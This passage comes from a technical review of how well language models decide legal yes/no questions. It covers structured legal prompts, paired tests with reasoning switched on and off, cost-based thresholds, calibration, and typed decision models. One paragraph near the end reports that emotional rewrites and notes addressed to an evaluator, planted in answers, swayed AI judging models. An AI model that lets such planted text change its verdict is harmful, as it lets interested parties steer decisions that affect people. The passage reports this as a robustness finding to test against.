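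The researchers then invented statutes that GPT-3 could not have seen in training, using made-up terms such as "rolang" and "portle". Even on the simplest of these, GPT-3 with step-by-step reasoning was right only 78% of the time. In 2,204 of one set of 2,272 errors, the model applied a provision that didn't apply. A builder should therefore count wrong YES and wrong NO answers separately.

### Results since 2025

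The best recent evidence for a legal form of reasoning comes from Onaga and Kano (翁長 and 狩野, 2025), in *法的三段論法に基づく段階的プロンプトによる司法試験自動解答*. They tested a four-step version of the syllogism on 511 COLIEE questions. The model states the facts and the issue, sets out the relevant articles, checks whether each legal requirement is met, and concludes.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Four-step syllogism |
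|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, Japanese version | 76.5% | 81.4% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 87.1% | 89.4% |

Both models gained more from the syllogism on questions that apply the law to a concrete case than on questions about what an article says. Llama's accuracy on the concrete cases rose from 74.7% with step-by-step reasoning to 85.1% with the syllogism.

One of these cases concerns the sale of a bicycle, with payment due on 20 April. The seller delivers it on 25 April, the buyer doesn't pay, and the seller claims interest from 21 April. The Civil Code says that interest runs from delivery. The step-by-step chain quoted this rule but still accepted the claim. The four-step answer applied the rule to the actual delivery date and rejected the claim. Onaga and Kano say they removed individual steps and found that each one helped, but they give no figures. On the most recent year of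 questions alone, Llama's score was the same with both kinds of reasoning.

A more detailed legal form did poorly in the 2026 competition. In *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*, Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 a five-step prompt with strict warnings against logical errors. This prompt scored between 78% and 90% on questions from 2018 to 2020, but exactly 50% on the 82 new questions. The same model scored 87.8% on the new questions when given twelve solved examples and no prescribed steps. Ngo and colleagues suspect that the strict warnings made the model answer "Incorrect" by default. Always answering NO would score about 50%, because about half the correct answers were NO. A fault in the program that collected the verdicts could produce the same score, so the result is weak evidence against legal reasoning in general. It does show that choosing a prompt on old questions alone is risky. *NOWJ@COLIEE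 2025* (2025) reports a similar drop in the previous year's competition, where a prompt with legal examples scored 74% on the official test after scoring 82% and 86% on earlier questions.

Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, who won the 2026 task, reached 96.3% by combining the answers of nine models (*Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles*, 2026). In a related task where the system also had to find the relevant articles, they replaced Qwen2.5-72B with the larger, newer Qwen3-235B and added an IRAC prompt, and accuracy rose from 79.3% to 91.5%. Because the model and the prompt changed together, it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from IRAC.

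*Unpacking Legal Reasoning in LLMs* (Yu, Huang and Shao, 2025), a Taiwanese study, divided six exam questions on family and inheritance law into 68 smaller ones. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy rose from about 83% to 94% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 84% to 90% for Grok 3, while the gains for ChatGPT-4o and Copilot were not statistically significant. But a legal expert reviewed the chain of thought at each stage and confirmed or corrected it, so the result supports working through a case with an expert and doesn't show what the prompt would achieve alone.

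Reasoning models can get worse when a prompt prescribes the form of their chain of thought. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 1,389 Chinese legal documents on insider trading. Legal experts designed a fixed order of analysis, from the inside information through the trades and illegal gains to the law and the penalty. Prompting with this order raised GPT-4o's score for reasoning quality from 68 to 89 out of 100. It lowered the scores of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 from 95 to 63 and QwQ-32B from 94 to 60. Another, OpenAI's o3-mini, improved slightly. Legal experts who read the weaker answers found misapplied provisions and invented analysis. Prompts that let each model plan its own order generally did better than the fixed one.

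These scores measure the written reasoning, not the accuracy of the verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers, including its own, although its grades agreed with those of human experts in 88% of a sample. Even so, a prompt that helps an ordinary model may need to be looser for a reasoning model.

Newer work on tax law suggests that structure helps modestly. *Imprompt* (2026), which presents a language for writing prompts as programs, reports that the majority vote of three models was correct on 59.1% of 276 SARA cases when the program ran in steps, compared with 54.3% for the baseline. Old test cases may now be in the models' training data, so *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) changes the tax rules and amounts in SARA and recalculates the answers. A model that has memorized the old answers, or the real tax code, will get many of the altered cases wrong.

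### Legal method or clearer instructions

These forms might help only because they describe the task better. An instruction to check every requirement of an article makes clear what a complete answer contains, and any good checklist might do the same.

Yu and colleagues' bar-exam results give this objection some support. Seven of their nine legal forms scored the same 75.3% on the 2021 questions, although the forms had very different steps and one ended with a discussion of damages. With an earlier GPT-3 model, changing "the hypothesis" to "the following hypothesis" produced two more correct answers, which was also IRAC's advantage over step-by-step reasoning. In their published example of an IRAC answer, the model writes "False" before explaining, so the explanation could not have affected that verdict. If naming IRAC made any difference there, it did so through the wording of the prompt.

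The Chain of Logic experiments are also consistent with the skeptic's explanation. GPT-3.5 gained most on diversity jurisdiction problems that required adding up several dollar amounts, which suggests that much of the benefit came from writing out the arithmetic. Servantez and colleagues also report that removing the labels for rule, facts and issue, which are a matter of presentation, lowered accuracy on personal jurisdiction by 25.9 percentage points. That figure needs checking. The personal jurisdiction task has 50 cases, so accuracy can change only in steps of two points, whereas a 25.9-point drop would fit the J.Crew task, which has 54 cases.

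*Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) comes closer to separating the two explanations. It tested models on hearsay, defined as an out-of-court statement that a party introduces to prove that the statement is true. One prompt defined the elements and had the model do everything in a single answer. In the full method, the model identified the relevant parts of the text and judged each element in separate steps, and a logic program combined the results. The model also had to choose between opposites, such as "in court" and "out of court".

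| Model | Solved examples | Free chain | Definitions in one answer | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.7% | 81.9% | 84.0% | 93.6% |
| o3-mini | 79.8% | 73.4% | 77.7% | 83.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.8% | 84.0% | 72.3% | 62.8% |

For o1, an early reasoning model, the definitions alone gave a small improvement over the free chain, and the full method added almost ten points, so better instructions don't seem to explain the whole gain. But the method also needed the added definitions, because the separate steps and the logic program scored only 77.7% without the pairs of opposites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse as the structure increased. The test had only 95 questions, and computer scientists rather than lawyers wrote the definitions.

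A cleaner experiment would give every prompt the same law, definitions, worked examples, answer format and length limit, but many comparisons don't. In *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026), for instance, the chain-of-thought prompt lists four steps and has an output limit of 512 tokens, while the direct prompt lists no steps and has a limit of 128.

With those conditions equal, a builder could compare IRAC with a sham form of the same length, such as "read, list, compare, answer". If the sham did as well, the gain would not come from IRAC's legal content. The builder could also keep the IRAC instruction but require the verdict first. With an ordinary model, any remaining gain could not come from the written reasoning. A third test could use the altered statutes in *Reasoners or Translators?*, since a model that applies the major premise should change its verdict when the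 rule changes. The builder would still need the basic test with reasoning switched on and off, which the next section covers.

### Fixed forms and open standards

A fixed form works best when the law specifies its conditions and how they combine. SARA's tax provisions are an extreme case, because the dataset's creators edited them to be self-contained and unambiguous (*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, 2025). Servantez and colleagues acknowledge that LegalBench's rules are also simplified so that each question has an objectively correct answer. Good results on such rules may not carry over to standards such as "reasonable", "fair" or "sufficient".

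Even the personal-jurisdiction rule contains an open standard. Nora's monthly visits make C fairly easy to decide, but it would be harder if she had gone to Michigan only twice, for one customer. The logical expression allows only true or false, so a borderline answer looks as certain as an obvious one. The meaning of N is also less settled than it looks in the formula. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a claim can be sufficiently related to a defendant's contacts even if those contacts did not cause it.

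The distortion is greater when a decision requires weighing factors. In a bail case, strong family ties might make up for one missed court date but not for five. A form with separate tests for "sufficient" ties and an "acceptable" attendance record, joined by AND, cannot express that trade-off. It also cannot represent several weak reasons that together justify a decision.

The J.Crew task shows how a literal reading can go wrong. Under the rule in the prompt, a blocker "typically includes" a ban on certain transfers and a requirement for the lenders' consent. But Servantez and colleagues describe the task as checking for either one, and their sample clause contains only the ban. A model that required both would reject that clause. GPT-4 was right on all 54 clauses when it received just the rule, facts and question, but made four errors with Chain of Logic. Reading the "and" literally is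 a plausible cause, though the researchers don't explain the drop and GPT-3.5 improved on the same task.

*LEGO* (2026) makes a related criticism of IRAC, arguing that it provides only a procedure, whereas legal reasoning moves back and forth between facts and norms, refining the interpretation of both. A judge may not know what "sufficient contacts" should mean until the facts expose a difficulty. A model that must settle the rule before it looks at the facts has less chance to revise its interpretation in this way.

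Letting the model reason freely at length doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested reasoning models on arguments from precedent, where a lawyer has to decide which differences between two cases matter. The models were accurate on the surface-level task but scored only 11% to 34% on the task requiring the most integrated analysis. They also used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones.

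For a rule with clear elements, a builder can have a lawyer write the logical expression, let the model answer each element, and have a program combine the answers. For an open standard, listing the relevant considerations and asking for one overall judgment is safer than requiring a yes or no on each. Many laws need both approaches. In Nora's case, the AND and OR can stay fixed while the model discusses freely whether her contacts are sufficient. With a reasoning model, it is sensible to start with a prompt that supplies the law and the required elements but lets the model choose the order of analysis, then test it against a stricter prompt on cases not used to write either.

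## Testing whether reasoning improves the verdict

A builder can test whether reasoning makes verdicts more accurate by running the same model on the same cases with reasoning on and off, then comparing the two verdicts in each case. The facts, the legal rules, the wording of the question and the program that extracts the answer should stay the same. The cases need known outcomes, and the builder should not have used them while writing the prompt.

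### Comparing verdicts case by case

Suppose a builder tests a model on 200 decided appeals, asking whether the court reversed the earlier decision. The numbers here are invented.

| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned answer right | 140 | 20 |
| Reasoned answer wrong | 20 | 20 |

Reasoning changed the verdict in 40 of the 200 cases, or one in five, even though the model scored 160 (80%) both with and without it. Because only two answers are possible, the verdicts differ exactly when one method is right and the other is wrong.

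Some of these changes in verdict may be ordinary variation between runs, which the builder can measure by running the direct prompt twice. The direction of the changes also matters. If reasoning corrected 20 wrong reversals and introduced 20 wrong affirmances, accuracy would stay at 80%, but the system would rule against appellants in 40 more cases.

McNemar's test is the usual statistical test for comparing reasoned and direct answers on the same cases. It uses only the cases where one method was right and the other wrong. If b is the number that only reasoning got right, c the number that only the direct answer got right, and N the total number of cases, the gain in accuracy from reasoning is (b − c) / N. If neither method were better, each of the b + c cases would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then occur only about 0.2% of the time,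 but one at least as uneven as 3 to 1 would occur 63% of the time, so a 3 to 1 split would be very weak evidence that either method is better.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, ran this test on the American law school admission exam. Of 1,037 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 38 right only with thinking on and 3 right only with it off. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the counts were 33 and 7. Both differences are far too large to be chance. Thinking raised accuracy by only 3.4 and 2.5 percentage points, because both models already scored over 95% without it. On a newer exam with 77 questions, GPT-5 got 4 right only with thinking on and none right only with it off. If thinking made no difference, a split this uneven in either direction would occur one time in eight.

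Claude Opus 4 gained almost four points on the logic questions and almost nothing on reading comprehension. The exam requires no legal knowledge, so it tests the ability to follow an argument more than the ability to apply law.

### Making sure that reasoning is off

A model may keep reasoning after a builder turns off its thinking mode. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the visible text that six models, including GPT-5.4, wrote before their answers. With thinking off, most models gave only the answer in about 80% to 100% of responses to yes-or-no questions, but almost never did so on open-ended mathematics questions.

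Visible reasoning appeared in about 5% of the yes-or-no responses. Adding the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" cut this to 0.1%, and accuracy stayed near 85%. Yes-or-no questions are therefore well suited to the test, but the format doesn't always prevent visible reasoning. When the researchers rewrote calculation problems as yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, still reasoned visibly in 37% of its answers. A legal question that involves calculation, such as one about an appeal deadline, might also prompt visible reasoning.

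A builder could force a direct answer by writing the start of the model's reply, but this can create an unfairly weak baseline. When Lei and colleagues started the reply with "The answer is", the average accuracy of four models on yes-or-no questions fell from 84% to 75%. The builder also has to check that the model reasons in the condition meant to include reasoning. With its thinking mode off, GPT-5.4 mostly gave bare answers to yes-or-no questions even when the prompt told it to think step by step.

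### Labeling sentences and choosing between answers

The legal evidence comes from tasks that resemble an actual decision to varying degrees. *LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026) asked six models to label sentences from Texas criminal opinions as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. Llama 3 8B, a small model, scored 65.4% with plain instructions and 75.9% with a prompt the researchers call chain-of-thought. Ten runs with the latter prompt averaged 74.7%, and a different template for the plain instructions scored 67.2%, so the gain could be as small as 7.5 points.

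Reasoning probably did not produce this gain. The published prompt asks for the label first, then a short justification and a confidence score, so a sentence's justification could not affect its label. The prompt also lowered accuracy for three of the other models, including a legal model whose accuracy fell from 60% to 29%.

Labeling a sentence is also very different from deciding a case. The judge has already reached a decision, and the model only has to recognize what a sentence contributes to the opinion. About 62% of the test sentences were facts, so a program that always answered "fact" would have scored only about three points lower than Llama 3 did with plain instructions.

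*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a task somewhat closer to judging. The model reads two answers to a Chinese legal question and picks the better one. The test has 1,331 pairs, and each model judged every pair in both orders. One group of 296 pairs covers decisions, such as predicting a judgment or a sentence.

| Model | All pairs, thinking off | All pairs, thinking on | Decision pairs, off | Decision pairs, on |
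|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2% | 86.9% | 86.7% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3% | 83.0% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.0% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 75.7% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.1% | 74.9% | 72.3% | 74.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that thinking usually helps, but no model gained as much as two points overall, and Qwen3-8B got slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.7's gain was about nine pairs. The researchers don't report how many choices changed in each direction, so many could have changed even though the net differences are small.

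The gains may be small partly because the task already contains reasoning. Except in the writing tasks, the researchers had asked for answers that gave an analysis before the conclusion, so a model with thinking off could still read two analyses before choosing. A judge deciding a new case doesn't have two such analyses to compare. Missing legal knowledge may also have limited the models more than a lack of reasoning did. When the researchers supplied a reference answer, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 86.1%.

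### Deciding whether time has run out

The closest evidence on yes-or-no legal decisions comes from *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests about time in Chinese law. In one task, the model must decide whether a particular version of a statute was in force on a given date. In another, it must decide whether a right has expired because its holder waited too long to use it, and in a third, whether the time limit for a lawsuit has passed. The last two tasks use 180 and 109 real cases, respectively, which legal experts checked.

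| Model | Statute in force, off → on | Right expired, off → on | Lawsuit out of time, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.9 → 90.8 | 59.4 → 69.4 | 60.5 → 70.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.2 → 92.9 | 77.2 → 74.4 | 83.0 → 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.8 → 90.8 | 62.8 → 64.4 | 67.7 → 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.2 → 78.9 | 62.2 → 57.2 | 77.1 → 69.4 |
| LegalOne-8B | 54.8 → 86.9 | 45.6 → 76.1 | 10.4 → 75.8 |

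The first two tasks show accuracy in percent. The third uses F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

Thinking raised every model's score by 24 to 32 points on questions about whether a statute was in force. The models probably already knew many of the dates. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the date a statute took effect, it was right 79% of the time without thinking and 81% with it. Writing the date down first may have made it easier to compare with the date in the question.

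The results on time limits are mixed. GPT-5.4 gained about ten points on both tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash lost about three on expired rights and nine on lawsuits. The model may have to find the right limit, choose when the period starts and notice anything that interrupted it. A long chain of thought could go wrong at any of these steps, but Li and colleagues do not explain Gemini's losses, and the loss on expired rights is only five cases. According to Lei and colleagues, thinking in Gemini 3 Flash can only be set to "minimal", not turned off, so its score without thinking may include some reasoning.

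Qwen3.5-9B lost accuracy with reasoning because it reached the 8,000-token output limit in 41 of the 180 cases on expired rights, and each unfinished answer counted as wrong. It was right in 74% of the cases it finished, compared with 62% for its direct answers on the full set, but the comparison is not fair because the unfinished cases may have been the hardest. Comparing both methods on the 139 finished cases would show whether reasoning helped when the model completed it.

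### Evidence from outside law

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful general evidence because it includes a case-by-case overlap. In this paper, a "judge" is a model that picks the better of two responses to a user's request. The results below are for Qwen3-4B.

| Type of request | Both right | Only thinking right | Only direct right | Both wrong |
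|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.4% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Difficult chat | 56.3% | 22.5% | 4.0% | 17.3% |
| Safety | 81.5% | 6.2% | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| Reasoning | 79.9% | 16.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

In ordinary chat, reasoning raised accuracy by less than one percentage point but changed about 4.5% of the choices. In difficult chat, it changed more than a quarter of the choices. Most of those changes corrected a wrong answer, but about one in seven replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

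Thinking raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by an average of 10.5 points across the four types. In Huang and colleagues' legal comparisons, it raised the accuracy of a model with the same name by only 1.7 points. The tests differ in language, prompts and difficulty, so the gap does not prove that legal questions benefit less, but it is a reason not to assume that a gain on general tasks will carry over to law.

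Sprague and colleagues found in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. Most of the models they tested are now old, but newer results partly fit the pattern. Thinking helped Claude Opus 4 with logic but not with reading, and it helped every model in *LexKairos* compare dates. Open standards such as "reasonable" lack the formal structure of logic problems and date comparisons.

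In the safety category, a rubric, which is a detailed list of what makes a response acceptable, raised Qwen3-4B's score more than thinking did. The model scored 84% with neither, 88% with thinking alone, and 95% with a rubric alone. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which is to apply a policy. Many legal decisions also apply a written standard, so a builder should test reasoning against a prompt that states the rule more clearly, as well as against a bare prompt.

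### When reasoning lowers accuracy

*Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in nine models, most of them small. Reasoning raised average accuracy from 57.0% to 65.5% when the models judged whether a contract supports a statement. It lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 37.7% when they chose the correct holding of a cited case from five options. It also lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 4.9% to 1.1% when they had to name every human-rights article that a state had violated.

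Some of this harm may come from the scoring. The scoring program could record the first option a response mentioned, so a chain of thought that rejected A before choosing C might count as an A. The 512-token limit may also have cut some chains short. Answer format probably explains some of the gains too. Nemotron-9B, which improved most on contracts, had often given direct answers that the program could not read.

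Better scoring would not remove every loss. *LexKairos* also tests whether models can identify which version of a statute was in force on a given date. Thinking slightly lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on this task, from 60.0% to 58.6%, but changed the kinds of mistakes more than the score. Among answers with the right statute but the wrong version, the share that left out the version label fell from 60% to 30%, while the share that invented a label where none belonged rose from 8% to 19%. Lawyers may find an invented amendment harder to catch than a missing one.

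*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports a similar problem with tasks that depend on exact recall. When Qwen3 models assigned standard codes to German tumor diagnoses, turning thinking on often lowered the share of exactly correct codes, though it slightly raised the share of partly correct ones. Reasoning can bring a model near the right category without supplying the exact code, and the same may be true of article numbers in a statute.

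### Instructions for models that already reason

Adding "think step by step" to a prompt may do little for a reasoning model, which writes a chain of thought anyway. Ku tested eight reasoning models with three prompts: a bare question, a detailed method for analyzing each option, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, respectively, on the 1,037 questions. None of the eight models showed a significant overall difference among the prompts.

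The models could still reason before giving their letter-only replies. A developer who compared a letter-only prompt with a step-by-step prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that reasoning has no effect, since the models may have reasoned under both.

Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School tested step-by-step prompting in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). It gave models without built-in reasoning a small average gain, but it also caused errors on some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took longer to answer.

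Comparing a reasoning model with an older model does not isolate the effect of reasoning either. GPT-4 scored 163 out of 180 on the law school exam in 2023, and GPT-5's result on the newer exam corresponds to a perfect 180. But GPT-5 got 72 of the 77 questions right with thinking off and 76 with it on, so much of its lead over GPT-4 probably came from other changes, such as better training data. A written chain of thought also does not guarantee a good score. Two small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored below 64% on both sets of questions.

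Comparing separate "thinking" and ordinary versions of a model may not isolate the effect of reasoning, because their training may also differ in other ways. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a study of models that judge responses involving images, includes a cleaner comparison that uses the same weights with thinking switched on and off. It found clear gains from thinking in smaller models and limited gains in larger ones.

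Even a test that changes only whether the model reasons measures just the value of reasoning at the moment of answering. Training a model to reason may also improve its direct answers, and the test would not measure that benefit. The test can also overstate the value of reasoning if the model is unusually poor with reasoning off. LegalOne-8B's score on lawsuit time limits rose from 10 to 76 with reasoning on, perhaps partly because its developers had not prepared it to answer without reasoning.

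### Cost and delay

Jayarao and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B used about 1.8 times as much computation with thinking as without it. The increase is modest because the model has to process the whole prompt either way. Response time can increase much more, since a model reads a prompt in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time. In the tumor-coding study, thinking took between 7.9 and 37 seconds per question, more than 100 times as long as a direct answer.

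A 37-second wait hardly matters in a single bail case, but testing 1,000 cases with ten runs each would take over four days at that speed if the builder ran them one after another. Jayarao and colleagues suggest using direct answers for easy cases and thinking for hard ones. The builder would need a way to tell them apart in advance, and a paired test can help if the builder breaks the results down by legal issue. In *LexKairos*, for example, the gains would justify thinking for questions about whether a statute was in force, but for questions about time limits the choice would depend on the model.

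## Setting thresholds and handling undecided answers

A system's threshold is the probability above which it answers YES. If the question is whether to detain a defendant, one system may answer YES whenever detention is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and another only when detention is almost certain to be right. The two will agree on clear cases but differ on doubtful ones. A YES or NO alone does not show which threshold a system used.

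### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that YES is the right verdict. A YES is then wrong with probability 1 − p, and its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong YES. The expected cost of a NO is p × the cost of a wrong NO. YES is the cheaper answer when p is above

p* = cost of a wrong YES / (cost of a wrong YES + cost of a wrong NO)

Suppose that YES means detention and that wrongful detention is three times as harmful as wrongful release. The threshold for YES is then 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. If the probability that YES is correct is 0.70, detention has an expected harm of 0.30 × 3 = 0.90 and release has an expected harm of 0.70, so the court should release the defendant. At 0.80, the expected harms are 0.60 and 0.80, so the court should detain the defendant. A system that picks the more probable word would detain both defendants, because its threshold of 0.5 treats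 the two errors as equally bad.

The formula requires the probability that detention is right. A model that learned from past rulings may instead estimate how likely a court is to detain. If courts detain too readily, the system will too.

Demir (2026) argues in *Commit or Abstain?* that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should decide how cautious a legal research tool is, because that is a decision about acceptable risk. The same argument suggests that a court or legislature should decide this for bail. Stating in the prompt how much weight to give each kind of error is not enough, because the model may apply those weights loosely and a reader couldn't tell from a bare verdict. A builder who has a probability for each case can apply the threshold outside the model and change it later without rerunning the cases.

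### The last word after a chain of thought

The probability of the word YES at the point where the model writes its verdict is the obvious source for p, but after a chain of thought it is often close to 0 or 1 because it mostly reflects the reasoning just written. In the invented robbery example from the first section, the overall probability of YES was 0.59, but a program that reads only the probability at the verdict would find 0.95 in 60% of runs. Each of those runs would clear a threshold of 0.75, although the overall probability is well below it.

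Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, traced this effect in a model that labeled texts as safe or unsafe. They cut off the model's reasoning after each token and measured the verdict probability at that point. For one harmless text, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. Across the false alarms they examined, the average probability of the wrong answer also rose steadily.

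This matters most where an institution sets a strict limit on false alarms. For bail, the limit might be that the system detains at most 1% of the people who should go free, and recall would be the share of people who should be detained whom the system identifies. At a 1% false-alarm limit, Chegini and colleagues measured an average recall of 40.0% for direct answers and 13.8% with reasoning, using a version of Llama 3 8B trained for the safety task. Reasoning generally raised accuracy in the same experiments, but when wrong answers also score 99%, the threshold has to be above 99% to exclude them, which also excludes most of the right answers.

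They also told models to answer "unsafe" only if at least 90% certain. On one set of user messages, this raised the recall of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 21.5% to 40.1%. The instruction narrowed the gap with direct answers but didn't close it. Averaging the scores from the reasoned and direct answers worked better. On a set of medical questions where reasoning did help, QwQ-32B's recall was 26.6% with direct answers, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the average. The models date from 2025 or earlier and neither task involved law, so a court with a strict limit would have to repeat the test on its own cases.

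### Other sources of a probability

A builder can ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues found that, at the 1% limit, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave an average recall of 10.0% for direct answers and 15.5% with reasoning, compared with 30.6% and 16.8% for the probability of the verdict word. Stated confidence did worse partly because models use only a few different numbers, which makes it hard to set a threshold precisely.

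The share of runs that return YES also estimates the overall probability of that answer, because each run can reason differently, but a precise estimate takes many runs. If the true share is 0.75, the standard error is about 0.14 with ten runs and about 0.04 with 100.

Even a unanimous answer is not certain to be right. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. They collected twelve answers on each of 93 contracts, varying how many other statements the prompt included. When all twelve answers agreed, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 92% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 86%. The vote share measures how much a model's answers vary, and a model can make the same mistake every time. Majority voting, which the next section covers, has the same weakness.

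A direct readout is much faster. At the point where the verdict is due, before any reasoning, the program reads the probabilities of the permitted answers and rescales them to add up to 1. If YES has 0.30 and NO has 0.10, the readout for YES is 0.75. A direct readout gives up any benefit of reasoning, and the order of the options can affect the result. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) found that reordering the options changed the top answer of Qwen3.5-27B in 37.5% of decisions. Averaging over the orders raised its accuracy from 62.2% to 64.2%. For a yes-or-no question, that means reading the probabilities twice, once with YES listed first and once with NO first, and averaging the results.

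### Checking calibration

Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. Among cases where the system gives detention a probability of 80%, detention should be the right verdict in about 80%. To check this, a builder takes cases with known outcomes that played no part in building the system, groups them by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

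ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share right in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in group b and N is the total. Suppose a system is 95% confident in 60 cases and right in 51 of them (85%), and 65% confident in 40 cases and right in 26 (65%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so a low ECE does not guarantee that any individual answer is correct. A system that gave every defendant the court's overall detention rate would be calibrated against that court's rulings but useless for telling defendants apart. Because ECE is an average, it can also hide a large calibration error near the threshold, so a court that detains above 0.75 should check the cases around 0.75 separately. For bail, predictions can be checked against actual behavior only for released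 defendants, as in the Pennsylvania data.

Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence. It applies the temperature formula from the first section to the verdict probabilities the model produces, using a T fitted on cases with known answers. Ding and colleagues needed a T of 1.61 for Qwen3.5-27B with no thinking and 4.07 after a full chain of thought, because the model's confidence had grown faster than its accuracy. With two options and a T of 4.07, a raw 99% becomes about 76% and a raw 97% about 70%, so only the first is above a 0.75 threshold. But the correction doesn't change how the cases are ranked, so it can't restore the recall that reasoning loses at a strict false-alarm limit.

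### Typed decision models

Since September 2026, developers have offered models that return a probability for each permitted answer and no text. The first of these typed decision models was TypeSafe's Jev, which opened for early access on 15 September (*Typed Decision Models*, 2026). The user supplies the facts, a question and the permitted answers, which can be just yes and no. TypeSafe says that it trains Jev to give calibrated probabilities, but it has not published the architecture or training data. Perplexity, Liquid AI, OpenAI and Microsoft now have similar models, most of them adapted from ordinary language models. Perplexity's, for example, is Qwen3.8-27B with its text output replaced by a component that scores the options (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026).

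*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with ordinary and reasoning models on 1,800 legal questions about contracts, court cases and Chinese law exams.

| Model | Type of answer | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Typed decision | 71.3% | 0.049 |
| SII-Decision-27B | Typed decision | 74.9% | 0.031 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Thinking off | 70.8% | 0.203 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Thinking on | 75.2% | 0.159 |
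| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Thinking off | 65.8% | 0.276 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Thinking on | 77.8% | 0.187 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Thinking on | 74.4% | 0.150 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Thinking off | 78.2% | 0.157 |

Jev was less accurate than all three reasoning models in the table but much better calibrated. Duan and colleagues built their own model, SII-Decision-27B, by training Qwen3.8-27B to give immediately the probabilities it would otherwise reach after reasoning. It was almost as accurate as Qwen3.8-27B with thinking on. The calibration results are not fully comparable, because the ordinary and reasoning models had to write their probabilities as numbers, while the decision models produced theirs directly. Only 200 of the questions were yes-or-no.

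Jev's low ECE may not carry over to outcomes that are truly uncertain. Duan and colleagues gave it problems with four possible outcomes whose probabilities could be calculated exactly from the information supplied. On 100 problems that supplied only the starting odds, Jev always picked the most likely outcome, but gave it an average probability of 89% when the true average was 36%. On another 100 that also included a clue, it picked the most likely outcome only 67 times. The reasoning models calculated the probabilities almost exactly in both sets. Whether a defendant will return to court is also uncertain, and an estimate of 89% would pass almost any threshold a court might choose, even if the true probability were 36%.

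A well-calibrated model can also be swayed. Lukassen and colleagues had eight decision models choose the better of two answers, then rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone. A typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. In a similar task, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports an ECE of only 0.019 for Jev 1.14, yet a note to the evaluator, added to an answer, swayed the model 23% of the time, compared with 3% for Microsoft's Decision-1. A court file contains text written by parties who want a particular verdict, so a builder should test whether such text can sway the model.

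Zhang and colleagues found that Jev answered 77.4% of the contract questions correctly, while Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 82.5% correctly at about six times the cost. Gemini still cost only about a seventh of a cent per contract, so cost alone is a weak reason to use a decision model for individual court cases. A decision model also gives no reasons that a judge could check or adopt.

### Reasoning only on uncertain cases

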